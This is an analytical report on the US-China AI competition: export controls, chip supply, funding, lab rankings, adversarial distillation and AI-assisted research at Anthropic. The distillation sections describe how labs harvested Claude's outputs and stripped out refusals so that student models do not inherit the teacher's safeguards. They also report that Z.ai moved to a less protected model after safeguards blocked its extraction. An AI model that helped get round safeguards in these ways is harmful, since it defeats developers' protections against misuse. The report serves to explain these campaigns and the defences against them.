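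The department announced new rules on 16 November. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes four main changes:

- It restricts shipments of advanced chips to foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres must check who owns their customers.
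- It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because of the risk that they will end up elsewhere. American companies are exempt if they file reports.
- It makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made in foreign factories.
- It formally abolishes the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced.

The rule took effect on publication, before the end of a 60-day comment period, so details may still change. Because it restricts shipments, it should affect planned data centres more than existing ones. It also exempts systems that recommend products or posts, which could be hard to enforce because the chips that run TikTok's video recommendations can also train a language model.

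On 23 November the Commerce Department also added seven Southeast Asian companies to its trade blacklist, including Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group reports that the department had delayed the step for months despite pressure from other officials. The controls depend on enforcement, which has been uneven.

Rhodium Group projects the ratio of American compute to the compute available to Chinese companies under two policies:

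| US policy | Ratio in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese companies rent through American cloud providers | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Enforce the rental rules, stop smuggling and withdraw H200 licences | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement makes a big difference in 2027. By 2030, China's success at making chips matters at least as much, since it cuts the ratio under strict enforcement from 17 to 5. China stays behind in every case. Rhodium Group thinks an inconsistent mix of the two policies is most likely, partly because Washington fears retaliation.

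Anthropic, which competes with the companies that tighter export controls would weaken, argues for them, saying that the chance to lock in an American lead may not last. Longtime Nvidia chief Jensen Huang, whose company profits from exports, argued that stricter rules would only speed up China's own chip industry. Wessner (2026), who has no such obvious stake, takes a middle position in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, arguing that controls can delay China but can't secure a lasting lead without investment at home.

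### How good are Huawei's chips?

Huawei makes the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. According to Feith, who writes for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times more powerful than Huawei's, and the gap could reach 17 times in 2027. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, new in 2026, is still weaker than Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

A company can partly make up for weak chips by using more of them, which takes more electricity and harder engineering. But Huawei can't make many. Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce between 62,000 and 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, about 1% to 2% of the 6.89 million from American companies.

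Chinese chipmakers can't buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so they do more work to make fewer good chips. A shortage of memory probably limits them more. An AI chip spends much of its time moving a model's parameters in and out of memory, and it needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor to keep up. Chinese suppliers make too little of it, so finished processors may have to wait for memory. Production should grow in 2027 and 2028 as the Chinese memory maker CXMT expands. CNAS recommends stronger controls on high-bandwidth memory to help keep scarce supplies from unauthorised users.

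These figures show how heavily Chinese labs still depend on American designs. ByteDance's Seed team alone would have about 360,000 B300-equivalents at the end of 2026, more than twice the highest estimate of Huawei's output for the year. Seed built up its fleet over several years, and other Chinese firms make chips too, but much of the fleet almost certainly came from Nvidia. Chinese labs were already dependent in 2024, when Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips and Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

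The best counterexample is LongCat 2.0, which Gul says Meituan trained entirely on Chinese chips. The claim is plausible. A fleet equal to 10,000 H100s would take less than a month to complete a run of 9 × 10²⁴ operations, enough for a model with 50 billion active parameters. Even the lowest estimate of Huawei's 2026 output equals about 155,000 H100s, enough for many such runs.

It is harder to supply a dozen labs with chips to run experiments and serve customers as well. LongCat 2.0 is also not among the five best Chinese models on the December version of the Intelligence Index, so no lab has yet reached even the Chinese frontier this way.

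### Is DeepSeek's $12 billion a lot of money?

In October DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion from Tencent and other investors, one of the largest private rounds in the history of AI. Peng (2026) explains in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that reports of the size differ. According to one report, the company was considering raising as much as $15 billion, while Chinese media put the figure at about 100 billion yuan, or roughly $14 billion.

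DeepSeek's $12 billion is a very large sum for a Chinese start-up. In the same week, the agent company Manus raised over $500 million, the chipmaker Biren sought about $510 million, and the video business Kling picked banks for a share sale of over $1 billion. But OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek's $12 billion would cover less than three months of that spending, and is less than OpenAI's compute budget for 2025. Anthropic raised $30 billion in a single round in February 2026.

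Bigger Chinese companies also spend less than their American rivals. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. That averages over $160 billion each, about nine times as much as Alibaba. Some of the difference reflects the chip controls, which limit the chips Chinese companies can buy. But Chan, in written testimony to Congress, names limited capital as a separate problem, especially for start-ups.

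Money also helps labs recruit. According to the Hoover Institution essay, American labs earn far more revenue, which pays for salaries that attract engineers from around the world, including China. Researchers also come for the chips, because ambitious scientists would rather work where their experiments don't have to wait for computing power.

### Why rising costs might leave few leaders

Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Economists call this a fixed cost. Industries with high fixed costs, such as aircraft manufacturing, tend to have few firms because only companies with many customers can spread the cost thinly enough.

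The cost of a top model has risen fast. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) collects estimates of about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, $4 million to $5 million for GPT-3 in 2020, $60 million to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023 and $500 million for GPT-4.5 in early 2025. Across frontier models, the average growth is about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a training run that cost $100 million in 2024 would cost about $19 billion in 2030. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projects that a single frontier model will need millions of chips by then if current trends continue, and that China will therefore need ever more resources "just to have a seat at the table".

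A simple calculation shows how this thins out the field. Suppose frontier labs together earn a certain amount each year after the cost of serving customers, and each must spend a fixed amount on research and training to stay at the frontier. The number of labs that can break even is at most the first amount divided by the second. In this invented example, earnings double every year and costs grow 2.4-fold:

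| Year | Combined earnings | Cost per lab | Labs that can break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120 billion | $30 billion | 4 |
| 2 | $240 billion | $72 billion | 3 |
| 3 | $480 billion | $173 billion | 2 |

If earnings grew as fast as costs, there would be room for four labs every year, and if earnings tripled, there would be room for more each year. Costs would therefore shrink the group only if they rose faster than earnings, and nobody knows whether they will.

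### Can efficiency or state money keep more labs in the race?

Grogan rejects the premise of this argument and argues that high training costs were mostly a product of circular financing. A cloud company invests in a lab, the lab spends the money on that company's cloud, and the spending then justifies a higher valuation in the next round. Amazon, for example, invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which trains on Amazon's cloud, and by February 2026 reported the stake as worth $60.6 billion. DeepSeek's R1 supposedly showed how little a top model needs to cost by matching OpenAI's o1 for less than $6 million.

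That example is weaker than it sounds. The $6 million covers one official training run of R1's base model, not the research before it. R1 also scored 3 points below o1 on the ECI. GPT-5 is better evidence for Grogan, because OpenAI pretrained it with less compute than GPT-4.5 and relied on post-training to make up the difference. But Grogan also declared in the article, published in March 2026, that open models had reached frontier performance. In December the best Chinese model of any kind was 18 points behind on the Intelligence Index.

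The chip controls may have encouraged efficiency. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese research shifted towards cheaper training and deployment after 2022. Around major American policy announcements, Chinese developers also copied open language-model projects for their own use more often. The increase was 0.143 copies per project per week, or about one every seven weeks, against 0.012 per week for American developers. The timing doesn't prove that the controls caused it. A more efficient method lowers the cost of reaching a given level of capability for everyone who knows it. That helps a follower stay close, but a lab with less money can lead only if it has methods that richer rivals lack or can't quickly copy.

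State support is a more direct answer to the fixed-cost argument, because a subsidised lab doesn't have to break even. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes China's open-weight releases as a deliberate strategy, backed by state policy and money, to make other countries dependent. The committee wants Congress to act against Chinese models, so it has reason to stress Beijing's role, but state funds do invest in the industry. Peng reports, for instance, that they are putting more money into Hua Hong, which makes older kinds of chip. Subsidies can keep a dozen labs open long after an ordinary market would have closed most of them. In the short run they do less to help any one lab reach the frontier, because extra money doesn't increase the supply of high-bandwidth memory.

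### Rich labs that still trail

SpaceX is the clearest example of how money doesn't guarantee leadership. Grok 4 had a huge training run, but the record it set lasted only 29 days. SpaceX now rents some of its computing power to other companies, including Anthropic and Google, which are both ahead of it. Meta's lab had nearly as much compute as Anthropic's at the end of 2025, and may have had more, since the estimated ranges overlap widely. Yet Meta has never held first place on the Intelligence Index. Google owns more AI compute than anyone but was seventh among labs in early September.

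Nevertheless, the three labs with the most compute at the end of 2025 were OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the same three that filled the Index's top ten a year later. Meta and SpaceX had less and ranked lower. Compute seems to be a fairly good guide to which labs can compete for first place, but a rather poor guide to which of them gets it. Part of the link probably exists because good models bring in money for more chips. Anthropic, for example, rushed to secure more compute in 2026 after demand for its models jumped.

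ByteDance will be a good test of how much compute matters among Chinese labs. Its Seed team's projected chip fleet is over seven times the size of DeepSeek's and about as large as Meta's was a year earlier, but no ByteDance model was among the five best Chinese models on the December Index. If chips are the main constraint on Chinese labs, ByteDance should overtake Moonshot and MiniMax soon, unless the November rule cuts off the foreign data centres it rents.

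## How do followers catch up, and can the leaders slow them?

DeepSeek is about three years behind OpenAI in chips, but in August it was only about eight months behind in capability. A follower can catch up this much because repeating a result takes far fewer resources than finding it.

### Why following is cheaper than leading

A leader also spends computing power on ideas that fail. Suppose a lab tries ten new ways of training a model, using 5 units on each. One works, and the lab uses 20 units on the final run, for a total of 70. A follower who knows which idea worked can test two versions of it and do the same final run, for a total of 30. These numbers are invented, but the saving could well be this large, since in 2024 experiments took most of the computing power that OpenAI didn't use to serve customers.

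Followers can sometimes catch up knowing only that something can be done. In September 2024 OpenAI showed that models do much better when trained to reason at length before answering, but it did not publish how it had trained them. About four months later, DeepSeek's R1 passed the first of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-mini, on the ECI.

Followers also catch up by reading published research and hiring staff from other labs. Osmonbekov (2026) explains in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that all large language models rely on "attention", a method that Google researchers published in 2017. Alberto argues in *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet* that OpenAI and Anthropic keep a similar pace partly because staff move between companies in the San Francisco Bay Area and take what they know with them. Alberto also argues that Chinese labs share their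 discoveries openly because none has enough chips to rediscover everything alone. Published research therefore helps everyone, but hiring probably helps Meta or SpaceX catch up more than it helps Moonshot.

These advantages shrink as a follower gets close. A lab that has caught up has nothing left to copy and must fund its own failed experiments. This helps explain how Chinese labs can stay within months of the frontier with far fewer chips, yet not take the lead.

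### How distillation works

Followers can also learn from the leader's model. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs or judgements of a stronger "teacher". Labs routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes this authorised kind from the adversarial kind, in which a developer distils someone else's model without permission.

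The basic method has four steps:

1. The developer collects many thousands of tasks at which the teacher is good and the student is not, such as fixing faults in a large program.
2. The teacher attempts the tasks, and the developer saves its answers, with as much of the working as possible. Qi Ruifeng, a Chinese AI entrepreneur writing on ifeng, explains that the most valuable part may not be the final lines of code but the record of how the teacher found the fault, ran tests and changed its plan when they failed.
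3. The developer removes bad examples, for instance by running the teacher's code and keeping only what works.
4. The student trains on the rest. At each token, training raises the probability p that the student gives to the token the teacher wrote. The penalty is −ln(p), which falls from 2.3 when p is 10% to 0.7 when p is 50%, and to zero when the student is certain to write the same token.

This can save a lot of computing power. Suppose the student solves a certain kind of task once in 100 attempts and the teacher solves it once in two. Working alone, the student would need about a million attempts to produce 10,000 correct solutions to learn from, while the teacher would need about 20,000 attempts.

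A stronger model can also act as a judge. The student writes several answers to the same question, the teacher marks each one against a list of criteria, and further training makes the student more likely to give the kinds of answer that scored well. The student learns from its own attempts, so it isn't limited to imitating the teacher. Judging an answer is often easier than producing it, so the student may become better than the teacher at some tasks.

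### What a student learns, and what it misses

Distillation works best for skills that are visible in text, such as reasoning, programming and using tools. Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, calls the benefits "very jagged". A lab can gain a great deal from a small amount of a leader's data if it has no training system of its own for a skill, but presumably much less if it already has a good one.

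An outsider training a student model normally sees only the text of the teacher model's answers, not its parameters or the probabilities it assigned to other words. The student can therefore learn a fact from the teacher only if it appears in those answers. Gudibande and colleagues (2023, cited in ziyunli's *AI-assisted annotations*) found that imitation copies a model's style more than its ability. However, their students were small, older models trained without long records of reasoning.

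A student model also doesn't learn from its teacher anything the teacher refuses to do. It doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguards either, because the student's developer can leave refusals out of the training data, and some safeguards are separate programs that check requests before the teacher answers.

### What American companies and officials allege

The accusations grew during 2026:

- In February, OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees were systematically harvesting its models' outputs, according to Just Security. On the 23rd, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of over 16 million exchanges with Claude, about 13 million of them by MiniMax.
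- In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China of running such campaigns on an "industrial scale", as reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A State Department cable then named the same three companies, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.
- In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses, as Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, reports.
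- After Kimi K3's launch in July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of training it on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. He also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American export controls cover (The Decoder).
- On 8 September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They wrote in a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026) that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy and not a supplement to it, and that the Chinese government probably knew.

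Two days later, Anthropic accused seven labs in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It gave counts for five of them:

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
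| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

The other two were SenseTime, which Anthropic says bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax. Several labs reportedly used Claude to judge material as well as to produce answers. Z.ai, for example, had Claude score training data and clean up reasoning it had already collected. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and used saved exchanges for training. Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests in ten days.

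China's foreign ministry called the agencies' accusations "groundless" and credited the country's progress to scientific and technological self-reliance, Osmonbekov reports. Qi notes that the attributions are Anthropic's own and that the companies have not publicly confirmed all the details. Anthropic competes with these labs and used its February report to argue for chip export controls. It has also faced complaints about its own training data, and in 2025 it paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books (Fortune, 2026). This history makes it awkward for Anthropic to complain about the campaigns, but it doesn't affect whether they took place.

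Some details in the agencies' account are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Their list of those models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, almost seven months after R1. GPT-5 could have helped train only later versions of V3, after the period the agencies give. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download.

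The agencies also say that Moonshot used significant amounts of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Anthropic says Moonshot's campaign mostly targeted its Opus models, and it describes only one attempt on Fable, by Z.ai. The general charge is still credible, because OpenAI and Anthropic each reported it from their own records and Anthropic says other companies confirmed some of its attributions. The claims about which data went into which model are much less certain.

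### What Moonshot worked out for itself

Chinese labs have also made advances that they could not have copied from another model's answers. Moonshot says that changes to Kimi K3's design, data and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient to train as its predecessor, measured by improvement per unit of compute. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes two of the design changes, one of which is called Attention Residuals.

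A language model processes each token in a long series of steps, called layers. In the standard design, each layer adds its output to a running total, and the next layer works from that total:

input to layer n = x + f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ₋₁

Here x is the model's starting representation of the token, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the outputs of the earlier layers. Every output has the same weight, whether or not it is useful to the next layer. Each output's share of the total also shrinks as more are added. If all the outputs are about the same size, one layer's output makes up about a tenth of the total after ten layers and a hundredth after a hundred.

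Attention Residuals replace the plain total with a weighted one:

input to layer n = a₀x + a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₙ₋₁fₙ₋₁

To set the weights, the model gives each earlier output a relevance score s. Each weight is proportional to eˢ, and the weights add up to 1. With three earlier outputs and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. A late layer can therefore draw mainly on an early layer's output, however many layers lie between them. The model learns how to score the outputs during training.

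Keeping every earlier layer's output available takes a lot of memory, so Kimi K3 groups its layers into blocks and weighs the blocks' outputs instead. In Moonshot's experiments, a model with this simplified version matched a standard one while using 20% less training compute, which makes each unit of compute worth 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as much. If the gain is the same at Kimi K3's much larger size, the other changes would have to supply another factor of 2 to reach 2.5.

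The second change, Kimi Delta Attention, reduces the computation and memory needed for long inputs. Ordinary attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, which for a million tokens means about 500 billion comparisons per layer. Kimi Delta Attention instead keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it as the model processes the input. Kimi K3 uses it in three of every four attention layers. In an earlier experimental model, it cut memory use by up to 75% and made output up to six times as fast on inputs of a million tokens. Brendan Burke, an analyst at Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese labs found such methods because they were short of compute.

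This is good evidence that Moonshot does original research, since a model's answers don't reveal how its layers connect. It is weaker evidence that Moonshot can take the lead, because Moonshot published both methods with code, and an American lab with many more chips can adopt them too. Qi thinks American companies have already adopted a lot of Chinese work on efficiency, which would help explain why some of their models are now so cheap.

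### How much does distillation explain?

EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much distillation contributed to Chinese progress. Any argument that it contributed a lot therefore has to rest on indirect evidence.

Part of that evidence is timing. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently thought the data was valuable, though this doesn't show how much its own model improved. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was released 37 days after Fable 5. That is long enough for Fable's answers to affect the last part of post-training, but Moonshot must have started pretraining the 2.8-trillion-parameter model well before Fable 5 came out.

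Kimi K3's weakness at hacking is the other main clue. The Decoder reasons that Anthropic's safety filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of hacking to learn from. This fits the test results, but so does the simpler explanation that Moonshot concentrated on other skills. Kimi K3 was also weak at very hard mathematics, which Claude doesn't refuse to do. Anthropic also found in its own experiments that distillation can help a model gain dangerous abilities in hacking and biology even when the harvested exchanges contain little about either subject. If general reasoning carries over that well, a lack of hacking examples shouldn't hold a model back so much.

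Lambert doubts that followers catch up mainly through distillation. He argues that most distillation is fairly harmless data processing, in which a lab uses a strong model to clean and refine material it already has. Many models can do that work, although one is usually best. Alberto adds that Kimi K3 beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI on several benchmarks, and that a student model can hardly surpass its teacher. Alberto's argument is weaker than it sounds, because a student can learn from several teachers, use one as a judge and then practise on its own.

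The volumes in Anthropic's table give a better reason to doubt that harvested answers were the core of these companies' success. If they were, the lab with the most of them should probably have been ahead. Alibaba had more than six times as many exchanges with Claude as Moonshot did from May to July, yet Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than Alibaba's best model in Epoch AI's September data, 157.3 to 156.4. The comparison is rough because it ignores other teacher models and the quality of the data, and some of the exchanges came too late to affect either model.

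Greenblatt's estimate of Kimi K3's pretraining gives a very rough upper limit on how much distillation helped. He put pretraining alone about eight months behind, while the finished model was four to five months behind. Distillation mostly improves post-training, so it could account for at most the three or four months that Moonshot made up after pretraining, and Moonshot's own work must account for some of those. The limit would be higher if Moonshot also used American models' outputs in pretraining, which is possible. On this evidence, distillation probably moved Kimi K3 forward by between a few weeks and a few months. That is a lot when the usual lag is seven months, but the agencies have not published evidence strong enough to justify the word "core".

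### Can the leaders stop it?

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. It looks for patterns typical of distillation, bans the accounts involved and can ask suspicious users to prove who they are. It also shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the original reasoning, which makes saved conversations less useful for training. Since Fable 5.1, it has added further protection for the hidden reasoning.

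In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave the first figures on how well such defenses work. Early evidence suggested that distillers were collecting 90% to 99% less data, measured in tokens of extracted reasoning (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Anthropic puts the false alarm rate below 0.1% and has banned tens of thousands of accounts (杨, *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, 2026).

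If the cut of 90% to 99% applied equally to exchanges, a campaign the size of Alibaba's would shrink from 151 million exchanges to 15 million at 90%, or 1.5 million at 99%. Anthropic blamed three labs for about 15 million exchanges in total in February, when it was already calling for urgent action. It has also said that distillers can make significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Anthropic can only count the extraction it detects, so the true reduction may be smaller.

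Distillers can also switch to a less protected model. Z.ai first tried to distil hacking skills from Fable, but Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's best model, because its staff judged their safeguards to be weaker. One company's defences therefore do little unless its rivals have similar ones, which supports the agencies' advice that American companies share what they know about these campaigns. The surest defence is to keep a model from the public. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, both of which it restricts.

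The agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. This could make stolen data much less valuable, but honest customers who came under suspicion would get worse answers without knowing it. Anthropic warns on a help page that protecting the reasoning will require some customers to adjust their software.

Legal action looks less promising. LawAI, a research institute, thinks a trade secret claim is very unlikely to succeed, because the law protects only information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and anyone with an account can see ordinary answers. It adds that hidden reasoning would be different. Anthropic's September report alleges that several labs obtained such reasoning, which might give Anthropic a stronger case. LawAI also thinks using false identities to get access could support civil or criminal claims under computer fraud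 law. But an American judgment is hard to enforce against a company whose staff and assets are in China.

The US government could add more of the accused companies to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, which would make it harder for them to buy American technology. But a listing didn't stop Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, from advancing. The Commerce Department listed it in January 2025, and 17 months later it released the best open-weight model in the world. A Lawfare article argues that the US government lacks the leverage to change the Chinese AI industry much, and that the Trump administration is unlikely to risk its relations with Beijing over distillation.

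It is too early to see any effect of the October defences on Chinese models' scores. MiniMax's M4, released on 3 December, only matched Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Intelligence Index, but MiniMax's founder blamed a shortage of computing power. The first real test will be the models that Chinese labs train in 2027. If distillation matters a great deal, those models should fall further behind than usual, especially in programming and agent tasks, where the campaigns concentrated. The November limits on renting foreign chips will make the result harder to interpret because they could also widen the gap.

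### Open weights and the models that stay closed

Open weights limit what any of these defences can achieve. If one Chinese lab distils Claude and publishes the resulting model, every other lab can adapt that model or train other models on its outputs, using its own machines and without Anthropic's permission. To keep a new skill from spreading, American companies would have to stop every lab that publishes its weights from distilling their models.

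Jin and colleagues found that open models spread well beyond the labs. American and Chinese developers adopted the main open models at similar rates just after release, but Chinese developers kept adopting them for longer. In every size class, outsiders' best fine-tuned versions repeatedly matched or beat the official release, though the gains were smaller for larger models. Open weights therefore seem to improve the capabilities of the many companies behind the frontier more than they advance the frontier itself.

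A rival that downloads a model also doesn't learn how to build the next one. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3, it promised to release the weights but didn't disclose the model's training data or methods. A rival can run the model, study its design and train on its answers, but would have to work out much of how it was trained.

Some Chinese models are now closed as well. Alibaba promised open weights for Qwen3.8-Max in July, three days after Kimi K3 came out, but withheld those of Qwen4-Max in November. Sharing makes sense for a lab that expects to learn as much from its rivals as they learn from it, but less sense for one that has moved ahead and wants customers to pay for access. If the strongest Chinese labs all stopped sharing, the smaller ones would lose their easiest way of keeping up, and the field of a dozen contenders would probably shrink. But one company's decision isn't yet a trend,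 and Moonshot, in which Alibaba is an investor, promised to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

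## Do unreleased models and automated research widen the lead?

Most estimates of the gap use release dates, but a lab's staff can use a model before its release. The best model is therefore usually unreleased, and outsiders rarely know how far ahead of the released models it is. If American labs hold their models back for longer than Chinese labs do, the usual estimates understate the lag. Unreleased models may also help their owners build the next ones sooner, which could widen the lead.

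### Mythos Preview: 105 days from staff to public

The best-known dates are those of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. scaling01 takes the earliest from the system card, the technical report that Anthropic published with the model:

- From 24 February 2026, Anthropic's employees could use the model.
- On 7 April, Anthropic announced it and opened it to selected partners.
- On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public. scaling01 thinks it is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview, with extra safety training.

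The whole process took about three and a half months. If a Chinese lab matched Fable 5 seven months after its release, it would reach that level about ten and a half months after Anthropic's staff had it.

The correction to the American lead as a whole is smaller, because other companies release models too. scaling01 converts Anthropic's own score for Mythos Preview to about 161 on the ECI. On 23 April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 161.7 in Epoch AI's data. Outsiders could therefore use an equally good American model 58 days after Anthropic's staff could, which makes the correction at that level about two months. At Kimi K3's score, the correction is only nine days, because OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro publicly passed that score on 5 March.

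Both corrections could be too small, since OpenAI's staff presumably had these models before the public did, and nobody outside the company knows how much earlier. They could also be too large, because the version Anthropic's staff had in February may not be the one it announced in April, which is why scaling01 uses the April date.

### Do Chinese labs hold models back too?

The lag between what the two sides have in-house is

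measured lag + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

Suppose the measured lag between American and Chinese releases is seven months, and the American lab releases its model three and a half months after its staff get it. If the Chinese lab waits one month, the true lag is nine and a half months. If it also waits three and a half months, the delays cancel out and the true lag is still seven months.

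No comparable date seems to be public for any Chinese model. The name V5 appeared in DeepSeek's code in October, which suggests that a model was on the way but doesn't show how good it was or who was using it. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing at American labs could add about a month to the gap. scaling01 also suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models in July because the law on releasing models with hacking or weapons-related abilities was unclear. Chinese models are weaker at hacking, so their developers have less reason to wait. But a lab short of chips might use a large model in-house for months before it has enough chips to serve it to the public.

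Chinese labs probably do release their models sooner, but the evidence is thin. Adding a month or two to the measured lag seems reasonable. Adding the full three and a half months would be right only if Chinese labs had no delay and no American rival released an equally good model in the meantime.

### How a lead could feed itself

A lab that builds a better model can use it to write training code, find faults and run experiments. Its researchers then find improvements faster, so the next model arrives sooner and is an even better research assistant. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the end point of this process recursive self-improvement, where an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic says it has not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

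Whether the process speeds up depends on how fast the remaining problems get harder. In an invented example, the first new model takes six months, and each model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before:

- If each new model takes 1.3 times as much work as the last, the waits shrink from 6 months to 5.2 and then 4.5.
- If each takes 1.7 times as much work, the waits grow from 6 months to 6.8 and then 7.7, even though the AI keeps getting better at research.

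Qi, the Chinese AI entrepreneur, applies the argument to the United States and China. In the past, Chinese labs could train better models by distilling a stronger Claude, so American progress helped them follow. If American companies now block distillation while using their own models for research, a steady lag could turn into a difference in research speed. Qi adds that there is not yet enough evidence that this has happened.

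Unreleased models matter more to this argument than to the measured lag. A developer has exclusive use of a model only in the months before release. Once the model is on sale, other American labs can use it in their own work, as far as the seller's terms allow.

### What does "26%" measure?

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's part in it on a scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 4 the AI "leads", meaning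 it does most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person only supervises.

By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

These figures are good evidence that Anthropic's staff now work very differently, though it is awkward that Claude did the rating. They are weak evidence about the speed of research. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who is sceptical of claims about an intelligence explosion, makes this objection in a note on Anthropic's chart. Many software teams already let AI write nearly all their code, but they release products only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have gained. He expects people to keep doing the work that is hard to specify as a task, and so to remain a bottleneck even if AI does every task that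 can be specified.

Anthropic's other figures have the same weakness. The Decoder reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but that Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median respondent said Mythos Preview multiplied their output by four, but Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower. The evaluation group METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic survey, noting that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

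Even so, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimates from the code figure that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old (Kwa, 2026). Some colleagues disagree. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every project needs a fixed amount of coding and of other work. Even instant coding would then only double the number of projects, and so at most double the amount of code. The amount of code rose eightfold, so one of these assumptions is wrong. Researchers may be using code in place of other work now that it is quick to write, which would be a real gain, or they may be writing a lot of code that adds little.

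### METR's estimate of a doubling

The best evidence on overall speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results, which compare progress since October 2025 with the previous year and a half:

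| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) |
| Anthropic's own version of the ECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same index with every developer's models included | 1.4 times |

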